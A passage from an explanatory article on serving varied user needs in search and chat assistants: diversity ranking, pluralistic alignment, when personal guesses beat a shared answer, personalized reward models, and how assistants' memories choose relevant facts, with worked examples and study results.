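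The first document satisfies half of the larger group, so that group's unsatisfied members fall from 0.70 to 0.35 of all users, and a document for the smaller group comes next. The smaller group ends up with three of the five places because the larger group's later documents are weak. A proportional rule would give it one or two. The gain over ranking by probability is modest. The chance of satisfying a user is 45% instead of 42% after two documents, and nearly equal for the two methods after five, at about 63%.

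Agrawal and colleagues also use the query "Flash" to argue against proportional lists. If 60% of users want the Adobe Flash player, a proportional list of ten results would include six pages about it, but the five pages other than the official site would add little.

Picking documents one by one is optimal if each document serves a single need, but otherwise it can miss the best combination. Suppose that two needs are equally common, one document satisfies either with probability 0.8, and two specialised documents each satisfy a different need for certain. The method picks the general document first, then a specialised one, which gives a 0.9 probability of satisfying the user. The two specialised documents together would have given a probability of 1. The method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

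In the paper's largest experiment, on about 900 queries, the method scored higher than three commercial search engines. But the researchers built and scored the lists using the same estimates of what users wanted. For a fairer test, they hired seven online workers for each of 200 queries to choose the category they most associated with the query and grade the results for it. The average score for the first five results, weighted by how many workers chose each category, rose only from 0.860 to 0.869, even though the workers chose different categories for more than 70% of the queries.

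Clarke and colleagues separate diversity, which deals with ambiguous requests, from novelty, which avoids repetition. Their example is a real set of 2007 results for "UPS", where a page about uninterruptible power supplies came third, between pages about the parcel company. That order makes sense if most people who wanted the parcel company had already found what they needed. To reward novelty, their measure gives a fact less credit each time it reappears in the list. With a discount of one half, the second appearance counts half as much as the first, and the third counts a quarter as much. A common technique that expands a query with words from its own top results usually improved scores on the traditional measures but lowered them on this one.

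These methods all maximise an average, so they can still leave out a rare need when the list is short. With two places for the ten people, the list with the best average is A and B, and the person who wants C gets nothing. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) proposes judging a ranking by its worst-off possible user. In Cooper's example, that user must read ten documents under the probability ranking principle and only two after the change. For the ten people, however, this standard doesn't distinguish A and B from A and C, because either list leaves somebody with nothing.

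### Which question to ask

Some questions help more than others. Suppose the system can ask each of the ten people only one yes-or-no question, the same for everyone, before giving a single answer. If it asks "Do you mean A?", the six who say yes get A and the other four get B, which suits three of them, so nine people are served. Asking about B also serves nine. Asking about C serves only seven, because one person gets C and the other nine all get A, which suits six of them.

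Users don't always reply to a clarifying question. If only half reply to one that covers all three needs, and the rest get A, then 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of users get what they need. That is 20 points more than with A alone, and half the gain if everyone replied.

A system can also choose each document based on the user's judgments of the previous ones, as Bookstein proposed in 1983. Agrawal and colleagues consider the need for feedback after every document a limitation. It is one for a page of ten links, but in a conversation the user can easily give that feedback by saying "No, the other kind."

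Asking a clarifying question also relies on users knowing what they need. A man who mistakes a heart attack for heartburn would choose heartburn from a menu, and the system would then drop the page about heart attacks. Listing the warning signs of a heart attack next to the heartburn remedies would give him a chance to notice his mistake. A question works well when the user knows something the system doesn't, such as which "transformer" they mean, but if the user may be missing a fact, the system should show it.

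Developers can also ask people questions before release, when collecting training data, but must decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to predict most people's preferences and spend a limited budget collecting true ones. They prove that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group badly served even when the budget could have met every group's minimum requirement. Each label goes where it removes the most error, so a group with slightly smaller errors may get none. Their method can give more weight to people whose preferences the LLM predicts poorly. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average performance between a model trained only on the LLM's predictions and one trained only on true labels. The people and their preferences were synthetic, and such preferences may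 be easier to predict than real ones.

### Three forms of pluralism

Chatbots can write an answer instead of ranking documents, which gives them more ways to handle a range of needs. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or a synthesis of them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
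- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

For the ten people, the first model would describe A, B and C, the second would give B to someone identified as wanting B, and the third would give A in 60% of conversations. So Overton pluralism, as in the first model, is a form of covering, while distributional pluralism, as in the third, is sampling. The third model is useful for piloting a survey, but a person who asks once gets one answer and can't tell that others exist.

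Each form also requires a choice that its definition leaves open. For the Overton window, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a window that is too wide makes weak views look as well supported as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering requires a decision about which perspectives to allow. A distributional model needs a population to copy, which is hard to choose for a general chatbot, and it repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful.

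Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey work up to October 2026 and argue that anyone who claims pluralism must also specify whose judgements are the reference. They classify the reference as a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a human reference clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

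Two proposed measures of Overton pluralism are coverage, the fraction of the views people hold that the model mentions, and validity, the fraction of the views it mentions that people hold. If people support A, B and C and the model offers A, B, D and E, coverage is 2/3 and validity is 2/4. Researchers need both numbers because a model could raise its coverage just by listing more views.

Researchers disagree about whether serving one person counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as steerable pluralism, since the model adopts a particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate subject, because showing that a model predicts one person well does not show that it represents a population, or vice versa. Their distinction is more useful to developers, who need different evidence for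 each claim.

### Errors that cancel out

Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of how a model can match a population and be wrong about everyone in it. Two groups of equal size choose between A and B:

| Share choosing A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Total variation distance measures the error as half the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The error is 0 overall, but ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 within each group. If a developer used this model to give each group its predicted favourite, group 1 would get B and group 2 would get A. Only 20% of people would be served, compared with 50% if everybody got the same answer.

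A prediction can also have a small overall distance from the truth and still miss a need entirely. If a model predicts shares of 60%, 40% and 0% for the ten people, the distance is only 0.1, but a system that relied on this prediction would never offer C.

### How well language models reproduce human distributions

Comparisons with real survey answers show models exaggerating groups' views more than reversing them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) the demographic details of real respondents to two surveys, one of American attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. They asked each model for the respondent's answer in one condition and for the probability of every option in the other.

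Asking for probabilities reproduced the overall spread of answers much better than asking for single answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1, was 0.011 to 0.023 on the American survey, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. On the values survey it was 0.037 to 0.046 for the three models that mostly followed the format, compared with 0.23 to 0.38.

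The same models predicted individuals poorly. The researchers compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the best model only tied with the table, at 59% correct. On the values survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table.

The models also greatly overstated how well demographics predict attitudes. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When the researchers used the models to identify which group held an attitude most strongly, the result was wrong in 50 to 72% of cases. The larger models exaggerated the effect of demographics at least as much as the smallest. These results concern attitudes, not relevance, and newer models or models given richer user profiles might do better.

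The result also depends on how researchers obtain a distribution. They can ask a model to state percentages, or read the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer as its next word. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that, for the same group and question, the two distributions can differ even in which answer is most likely. A developer who claims that a model matches a population therefore has to specify which distribution matches.

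### Why a population match guarantees nothing to one user

Suppose a system gives the ten people exactly the right mix of answers: six get A, three get B and one gets C. The number of people who get the answer they need still depends on who gets which answer.

| Who gets which answer | People served |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the answer they want | 10 |
| The system deals out the answers at random | 4.6 on average |
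| The four who want B or C get A, and four of those who want A get B or C | 2 |

All three rows match the population perfectly, so a test that compares only the overall shares would give them the same score. At least two people here must get the answer they want, because there are six copies of A and only four people who don't want it. If people were evenly split between two answers, the shares could match perfectly without anyone getting the answer they want.

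Knowing how common each need is within smaller groups helps narrow down what a user might want, but doesn't settle it. If 80% of a group want A and the system knows nothing else about its members, the best single answer it can give them all is A, which fails one in five. To identify those people, the system needs evidence about them as individuals, and that evidence helps only if guesses based on it are right more often than giving everyone A.

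## Estimating when a personal guess beats the shared answer

The shared answer serves six of the ten people who typed the same request. Perfect personalization would also serve the other four, but real systems have to guess what each person wants. A system that guesses correctly for 75% of users serves 7.5 people in ten on average, 1.5 more than the shared answer. At 60% accuracy it gains nothing, and at 50% it does worse than the shared answer, which requires no information about users.

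### The break-even rule

Suppose that the best shared answer suits a fraction *m* of users and that a personal model guesses right for a fraction *p*. Then

gain from knowing = 1 − *m*

gain from guessing = *p* − *m*

A personal guess beats the shared answer only if *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than *m*, the share of users who want the shared answer. When 95% of users want A, a model that guesses right 90% of the time makes the service worse than giving everyone A.

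A system doesn't have to personalize for everyone or for no one. It can give A by default and depart from it only for users about whom it has good evidence. A departure helps a user who didn't want A if the new answer is right, and it harms a user who did want A. If the user wanted neither answer, nothing changes. So

gain = fraction of users helped − fraction of users harmed

For example, suppose that half the people who want B have looked up a related subject before, while only a tenth of everyone else has. Of 100 users, 22 have done so, of whom 15 want B, six want A and one wants C. If the system gives B to those 22 users, 15 gain the answer they want and six lose it, so the number served rises from 60 to 69.

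If the history were only twice as common among people who want B as among people who want A, the system would help as many people as it harmed, because A is twice as popular as B. Similarly, evidence for C has to be more than six times as common among people who want C as among people who want A for guessing C to help more people than it harms. Rarer needs therefore require stronger evidence. A guess can still be worth making even if it is probably wrong. If a user has a 40% chance of wanting B and a 30% chance of wanting each of A and C, B is the best single answer.

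The accuracy a personal guess has to beat also differs between users. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, calculated how often the majority's choice between two texts matched each user's own. It matched 81 to 87% of the time for the five busiest annotators in a collection of Reddit summaries, and 33 to 93% of the time for eight simulated users in another collection. A personal model can add very little for the user at 93%, but for the user at 33%, always picking the opposite of the majority's choice would be right 67% of the time.

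Even perfect knowledge of a user's tastes would not bring accuracy to 100%, because people contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues treat a user's consistency as the ceiling on accuracy and think it probably does not exceed 0.9 for real people. If so, personalization could improve accuracy for the Reddit annotators by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Blending the personal estimate with the group's

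A system with a little evidence about a user can combine it with what it knows about everyone else. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the personal estimate towards the group's average:

estimate = *w* × user's average + (1 − *w*) × group's average

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of ratings from the user. The constant *k* is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance of people's averages around the group's. When *n* equals *k*, the user and the group get equal weight.

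Suppose people rate long answers 6 out of 10 on average, and a new user has rated three of them with an average of 3. If *k* is 3, then *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 4.5. If the user has rated 27 long answers in total and still averages 3, *w* is 0.9 and the estimate is 3.3.

*k* depends on how much of the disagreement between people is persistent. When each person's ratings vary but people's averages are similar, *k* is large and the system should mostly follow the group. A few ratings are enough for a personal guess to beat the shared answer if tastes differ and each person rates consistently.

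Shrinkage reduces the average error over all users, but it can increase the error for unusual users. Someone who truly rates long answers at 1 will get too many of them until they have given many ratings. A system can reduce this problem by pulling the estimate towards the ratings of similar users. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, suggest that a search engine could rely first on the individual's data, then on a group's, and finally on everyone's.

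### What perfect knowledge would be worth in web search

Their study is the classic attempt to measure the gain from knowing what each person finds relevant. The researchers asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate at least the top 40 web results for a query as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally. Participants either repeated a search they had made that day or chose a query that interested them, such as "cancer" or "bread recipes", from a list. This produced 699 sets of ratings for 119 queries, 17 of which had ratings from at least six people.

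To score a ranking, the researchers used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which also appeared in the tests of consensus labels. Each result has a gain, *G*, which was 2 for highly relevant, 1 for relevant and 0 for not relevant. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) counts the first result in full and divides the gain of each later one by the logarithm of its position:

DCG = *G*(1) + *G*(2)/log₂ 2 + *G*(3)/log₂ 3 + *G*(4)/log₂ 4 + …

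Dividing this by the DCG of the user's ideal order gives nDCG, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Two people rated results for "slr digital camera". The best single ranking for both puts the pages with the highest total gain first:

| Position | Page | Gain for user A | Gain for user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia's "DSLR" page | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A guide to professional cameras | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Canon's product page | 1 | 0 |
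| 4 | A gallery of camera reviews | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Another Wikipedia page on these cameras | 1 | 0 |

For user B, this joint list has a DCG of 2 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 = 3.5. B's ideal list would move the gallery up to third place, for a DCG of 2 + 1 + 1/1.585 = 3.63. The joint list therefore scores 3.5 / 3.63 = 0.96 for B, and the researchers report 0.97 for A, so the shared ranking is nearly as good for each of them as their own ideal list.

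Other people differed much more, even when they described the same need. Three participants rated 40 results for the query "Microsoft", and all three wrote that they wanted information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 were wanted by at least one of them, but at least two of their ratings agreed on only six of those 26. Apart from the 14 pages that nobody wanted, the company's home page was the only one that all three rated alike. Teevan and colleagues think the descriptions were too vague to show how the participants' needs differed. Some of the difference could also be label noise, which a second round of ratings would have helped to measure.

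As the researchers added people to a group, the score of the best joint ranking fell further below 1, steeply for the first few people and then levelling off. They call the gap between this score and 1 the potential for personalization. The gap looked smaller when they measured it with clicks instead of ratings, probably because people tend to click whatever is at the top.

This gap is only part of the difference between a real search engine and an ideal one. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), the same three researchers reported that, for five queries, the best joint ranking had a DCG 23% higher than the search engine's, and the best individual rankings had a DCG 38% higher. So a better ranking for everyone could have delivered more than half of the possible improvement without any personal data, though the sample was small and a joint ranking for more people would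 probably have done worse.

### What guessing achieved

Teevan and colleagues then built a system that estimated how relevant each result was to a particular person. One part compared the result with text the person had written or viewed on their computer, including emails and calendar entries. Another moved up pages and sites the person had visited before. The table gives the average nDCG over all 699 sets of ratings.

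| Ranking | nDCG |
|---|---|
| Content of the person's computer | 0.47 |
| Sites the person had visited | 0.53 |
| Ordinary web ranking | 0.57 |
| Web ranking blended with both personal signals | 0.59 |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's ratings | 1.00 |

Either kind of personal evidence alone did worse than the ordinary ranking, which draws on sources such as links between pages. The blend did significantly better than the ordinary ranking, but closed only about 5% of the gap between it and perfect knowledge. The blend mostly left the first few web results in place and rearranged those further down.

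In a five-week trial, 170 employees used a version that showed three personalized results above the normal list. They clicked in that area for 5.5% of queries, compared with 4.3% when it showed the top three ordinary results. The researchers withheld personalization from about 5% of queries to make this comparison, but most of the ordinary results came from another 31% of queries, for which the system had found too little in the person's files to personalize. Those queries may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of personalization.

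The trial also shows why a system should give personal evidence more weight when there is more of it. When one to five items in a person's files matched the query, people clicked on personalized results 4.2% of the time, no more often than on ordinary results. When more than 100 items matched, the rate was 7.5%.

### Which queries benefit

For some queries, personalization can offer almost no improvement. *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies* (Dou, Song and Wen, 2007) tested five personalization methods on the search logs of 10,000 MSN users, with 11 days of data for learning and a twelfth for testing. In 57% of the test queries it analysed, people had clicked only the top results, so no reordering could help.

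To find queries on which people differ, Dou and colleagues used click entropy:

click entropy = −Σ *P*(page) × log₂ *P*(page)

where *P*(page) is the page's share of all clicks for that query. If everyone clicks the same page, the entropy is 0. If the ten people each click the one answer they want, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the entropy is 1.30. An even split between three pages would give 1.58.

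Two of the methods moved up pages that the user, or 50 people with similar interests, had previously clicked for the same query. On queries with an entropy below 0.5, the better method improved the ranking score by only 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. On queries with an entropy of 2.5 or more, both methods improved it by over 23%. The overall improvement was about 1.4%.

The other three methods described each user by their interest in 67 topics, based on pages they had clicked. These profiles improved results for many queries but harmed more, and made results worse on average. They were especially harmful when entropy was low. Dou and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office" and probably wants Microsoft's software, not sport. The long-term profile improved as the number of past queries grew to about 70, but then became more erratic, perhaps because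 people with long histories search for many unrelated things.

The click methods succeeded mainly by helping people find pages again. When users repeated a query and the top results had not been enough, their past clicks raised the ranking score from 45.7 to 59.5. Their own clicks didn't help with queries they had never made. The test may understate how much personalization could help, because it counted a page as relevant only if someone had clicked it in the original ranking, and people rarely click results they don't see.

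High click entropy doesn't always mean that people disagree. Someone looking for song lyrics may open several pages, and if everyone opens the same ones, entropy is high even though one ranking suits them all. Measuring the entropy of each person's own clicks helps separate these cases. In *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) add that variation in clicks depends on the task and the quality of the results. They built models to predict which queries would benefit from personalization. According to a 2008 blog post with the same title, the most useful features of the query were its length, the number of suggestions the search engine offered and whether it contained part of a web address.

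Rare queries are a harder case because people seem to differ most on them, and the system has the fewest other users to learn from. Li, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Reexamination on Potential for Personalization in Web Search*, used kappa to measure agreement in clicks in logs from AOL (English) and Sogou (Chinese). On AOL, kappa was above 0.6 for queries that more than 20 people had made, and it fell steadily for rarer ones. On Sogou, it stayed below 0.6 even for popular queries.

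### Predicting one person's verdicts

Researchers can also test personal guesses against people's stated verdicts. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 verdicts on pairs of chatbot replies from 32 trained annotators for *PERSONAJUDGE*. For each pair, the annotator chose one reply or "neutral". Twenty-one annotators judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness; ten did both. Each gave 100 verdicts per task while software recorded what they looked at and for how long. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay and explained their choices aloud.

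The researchers kept 60 of each person's verdicts for testing. From the other 40 they took one, two, four or eight examples, put them in an LLM's prompt and asked the LLM to predict the person's verdict on a new pair. Some prompts also included the explanations, the viewing records or both. The four LLMs dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
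|---|---|---|
| LLMs without examples, on average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| LLMs with the person's examples, averaged over all set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Explanations helped the most, though they took about five times as long to collect as the viewing records, which tended to make predictions worse.

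Examples from an annotator could help an LLM predict that person's judgments just by showing it what the task is like. To check this, He and colleagues also scored predictions made with other annotators' examples. Predictions made with the target annotator's own examples scored 2.8 percentage points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 higher on helpfulness, so those examples did carry information about the person. On harmlessness, this advantage was absent with one example and rose to about four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and hardly changed with more.

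He and colleagues then compared the method with simpler predictors, using only pairs on which at least two of three annotators had agreed:

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three annotators | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| PersonaJudge, averaged over all set-ups | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| The person's own most frequent verdict | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| The most frequent verdict overall | 0.451 | 0.343 |

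The consensus scores far higher, but its score is inflated because the target annotator is one of the three whose choices determine it. If all three had chosen at random among the options, the majority would still have matched an annotator's choice 71% of the time, on average, on pairs that had a majority.

It is fairer to compare the personal simulation with one other annotator's verdict, whose accuracy can be roughly estimated from the published figures. On harmlessness, about 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. Each split pair has one such verdict out of three, so about 61% of pairs were split and 39% were unanimous. Two annotators always agree on a unanimous pair and agree a third of the time on a split one, so one annotator's verdict would match another's about 0.39 + 0.61/3 = 60% of the time. The same calculation for helpfulness gives 53%. By this measure, the personal simulation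 is well behind another annotator on harmlessness and about level on helpfulness.

Personalization matters most when someone departs from the consensus, since the consensus is then wrong by definition. PersonaJudge correctly predicted 36.7% of these verdicts on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. According to He and colleagues, any success here must come from information about the individual, but guessing randomly among the three options would be right 33% of the time. They also found that the LLMs departed from the consensus more often when the annotator did. This is weaker evidence than the control, because a judge with no personal information might also depart more often on pairs that divide people.

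The break-even rule implies that switching from the consensus to the simulation would correct about seven of every 100 harmlessness verdicts and make about 38 correct ones wrong. But a working system rarely has three people's verdicts on a new answer. If the alternative is an LLM given no examples, the best set-up improves on it by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness.

The prompts probably limited the method's performance because, where possible, they contained equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples, which hid how often each person chose "neutral". Annotators chose it for 44% of harmlessness pairs and 31% of helpfulness pairs, while the LLMs given examples predicted it for only 10 to 20%. Giving the model each person's usual rate would be an easy way to personalize its predictions. The rate also seems fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the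 two tasks for the ten people who did both.

The simulation was least accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the others, and these are the people a shared standard serves worst. No annotator judged the same pairs twice, so the study can't show how much of this difficulty came from annotators being inconsistent in their own judgments.

### Reward models for individual users

Chatbot developers can build guesses about each user's preferences into the reward model. If two users have opposite tastes, a shared reward model averages their preferences and may satisfy neither of them, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

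Training a separate model for each user avoids this but needs a lot of data. Dong and colleagues found that it worked well on collections with 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons from five to eight users. Methods that share information between users improved on it there by at most 6%. Most people will never give a chatbot close to that much feedback.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce what the system must learn about each user. They assume that everyone's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients:

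score of an answer for user *u* = λ₁(*u*) × φ₁ + λ₂(*u*) × φ₂ + …

Each φ measures one quality of the answer and is the same for everyone, while each λ is the weight that a user gives to that quality. The method works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons from many users and learn the φ functions from them.
2. Show a new user two answers and ask which is better.
3. Estimate the user's weights from their choices so far.
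4. Choose the next pair of answers so that the user's choice will reduce the remaining uncertainty the most, and repeat.

Suppose that φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures technical detail. A short answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a technical answer scores 0 for brevity and 1 for detail. For a user who gives brevity a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 0.5, the total scores are 2 for the short answer and 0.5 for the technical one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this user prefers the short answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. In practice, the model learns the qualities from data, and they may be harder to name. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same basic design, with fixed shared scores and a small set of weights for each new user.

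Shenfeld and colleagues could estimate a user's weights using 10 to 20 questions, and with simulated users five were enough to beat the shared reward model. Their method also penalizes large weights. This resembles shrinkage towards the average user's preferences, but it pulls a new user's estimate towards no preferences instead.

Other methods need similar amounts of data. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracies of 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% with one, two, three and four comparisons per user, so the gains stopped after three. Adding information from groups of similar users raised the three-comparison accuracy to 74.3%. *CoPL* (2025) tests its method with 8 or 16 comparisons per user, while *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 for each new user in a dataset of real annotators' choices between summaries.

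The lowest of these numbers are probably too optimistic for real people. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), three widely used tests rely on constructed or simulated users. Some of these users differ only in which quality of an answer they favour, and others are mixtures of existing reward models. In two of *CoPL*'s tests, every user belongs to one of two groups, so a model only has to identify the group. Dong and colleagues also point out that synthetic users are perfectly consistent. In terms of shrinkage, these users' *k* is close to zero, so the system can learn nearly everything about them from a handful of choices. A person who wavers has to answer more questions before the result is reliable.

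Some methods try to work with fewer answers from the user. In *PerSPL* (2026), a personal model labels extra responses on the user's behalf, then trains on the labels it is confident about. This provides more training data, but if the model is wrong about the user's preferences, the extra labels may reinforce the mistake. The method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) needs no comparisons from the user and relies instead on material such as their past reviews. On three datasets, it matched a leading method that learns from comparisons, but the score measured how closely the output's wording matched a reference text, not whether the user would find it relevant.

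Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method with real users, who preferred its answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time, above the 50% break-even point for a choice between two answers. But tuning may have made the answers better for everyone, so a stricter test would compare each user's tuned answers with answers tuned to a different user, much like the control in PersonaJudge.

A personal model can also lose abilities that the shared model had. Dong and colleagues found that personalization lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. A developer has to subtract these losses from any gain in matching the user's preferences.

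## Choosing which facts about a user should affect an answer

A reward model represents a user's tastes as numbers. Chat assistants with a user memory mostly keep facts in plain sentences instead, such as "The user is vegetarian". They personalize an answer in five steps:

1. Extract facts about the user from past conversations.
2. Store them, and update or delete them later.
3. Retrieve some or all of them when the user makes a new request.
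4. Decide which of the retrieved facts should affect the answer.
5. Write the answer.

The fourth step is a relevance judgement about a fact instead of a document. If *m* is a stored fact, then *r*(*u*, *q*, *m*) is 1 when user *u* would want the answer to request *q* to take *m* into account, and 0 otherwise. A system can use a separate model to make this judgement, but many don't. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of assistants that put all the stored text in front of the user's request, so the model has to judge which facts are relevant while it writes the answer.

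### One request and two stored facts

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for audio to help her fall asleep. Its memory includes the facts that running water keeps her awake and that she likes music with a strong rhythm. The second fact comes from an example in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | A fact that should change the answer | A fact that should not |
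|---|---|---|
| Extract | She once said that the sound of running water keeps her awake | She once asked for songs with a strong beat to run to |
| Store | "Running water keeps the user awake" | "The user likes music with a strong rhythm" |
| Retrieve | Retrieved, because it is about sound and sleep | Retrieved, because it is about music |
| Decide | Relevant: rain and ocean waves are common suggestions and would not work for her | Irrelevant: she is trying to sleep |
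| Write | Suggest soft piano or a quiet story, and leave out rain and waves | Give the same answer as without this fact |

If the assistant gets the fourth step wrong, it may recommend fast dance tracks. But the problem began earlier, when the stored sentence left out that she wanted a strong rhythm for running. A relevant fact also doesn't have to appear in the answer. A list without rain on it helps her just as much if the assistant doesn't mention that she dislikes running water.

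### Memory in current assistants

As of late 2026, the makers of the main assistants leave the fourth step largely to the model. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT selects which available information is relevant to a response. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini determines whether a user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves facts under separate topics during a chat and carries them into new conversations.

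Users have more control over what the assistants store and retrieve:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps | Topics saved from chats and from tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating work | Past chats, standing instructions, Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube |
| Switching memory off | Turn off Memory in settings | Pause memory, or reset it to delete everything | Turn off past chats or disconnect apps |
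| A single conversation | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Use an incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory | Turn personalization off for that chat, or redo one answer without it |
| Removing one fact | Delete it and the chats or files it came from | Edit or delete the topic | Delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that holds it |

Features vary by plan and region. Gemini's version, for example, is a beta that Google does not offer in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini uses past chats by default but connects to users' apps only if they opt in.

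Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans but leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. This protects privacy, though it can also exclude facts that should change an answer. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for recipe suggestions only if the user opts in.

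ChatGPT also offers some control over the fourth step. It can list personal sources below an answer, and users may be able to mark each one as relevant or not relevant, which provides first-party judgements about individual facts. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer, and users can't mark a fact that ChatGPT should have used but didn't.

In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of a background process that combines information from many chats and keeps it up to date. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists three aims for good memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. An assistant could meet all three and still bring up irrelevant facts, such as a user's camera when they ask about tax.

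### Errors in the stored facts

Researchers have mostly tested personalization on invented users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead used 550 real conversations from 50 users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The researchers collected almost 19,000 human judgements on three stages of personalization: extracting facts about users, matching those facts to requests, and writing answers. They told users apart by internet address, so some of the 50 may be several people who share a connection.

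In the first stage, an LLM extracted facts and three annotators marked each one as accepted, uncertain or rejected. They found an additional 22% of facts problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 uncertain cases by cause. The most common were:

- Overgeneralization (54%). From one translation request, the LLM concluded that the user "is learning French".
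- Missing evidence (20%). Nothing in the visible part of the conversation supported the fact.
- Confusing the task with the user (16%). From a request about a fictional cover letter, the LLM concluded that the user "has five years of marketing experience".

The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31, so judging when an inference goes too far is partly a matter of opinion.

Many of these errors were fixable. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels to detect problematic facts. It caught 93% of them, but about four in ten of the facts it flagged were fine. These false alarms do limited harm because the system sends flagged facts back to the first LLM, which can reword them instead of deleting them. In a small trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

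### Too many facts judged relevant

A correct fact about a user can still be irrelevant to a request. For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues paired facts about the WildChat users with 41 requests from another dataset, which gave 3,969 pairs. Three annotators and five LLMs judged whether each fact should affect the answer in any way, even if the answer didn't mention it.

Each annotator labeled about 20% of the pairs "yes", while the LLMs labeled 40 to 60% "yes". According to the majority of annotators, over 60% of the facts each LLM selected were irrelevant. As in the Brazilian study, the LLMs agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) much more than with the annotators (0.30). Agreement among the annotators was 0.43.

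The annotators judged facts about strangers, and their majority vote became a consensus target. The actual users might have wanted the assistant to use more or fewer of these facts. The researchers also removed user-request pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant facts, so the share of relevant facts is probably lower in ordinary use.

Feng and colleagues found the same tendency in clearer cases. Their test, RPEval, has 953 checked pairs of a request and a preference. An LLM wrote the requests first, then invented preferences to fit three labels. "Ignore" means that the preference should not affect the answer, "support" that the answer should include suggestions based on it as well as general ones, and "dominate" that the whole answer should follow it. The researchers compared people with Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5:

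| Correct label | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 86% | 6–38% |
| Support | 100% | 34–84% |
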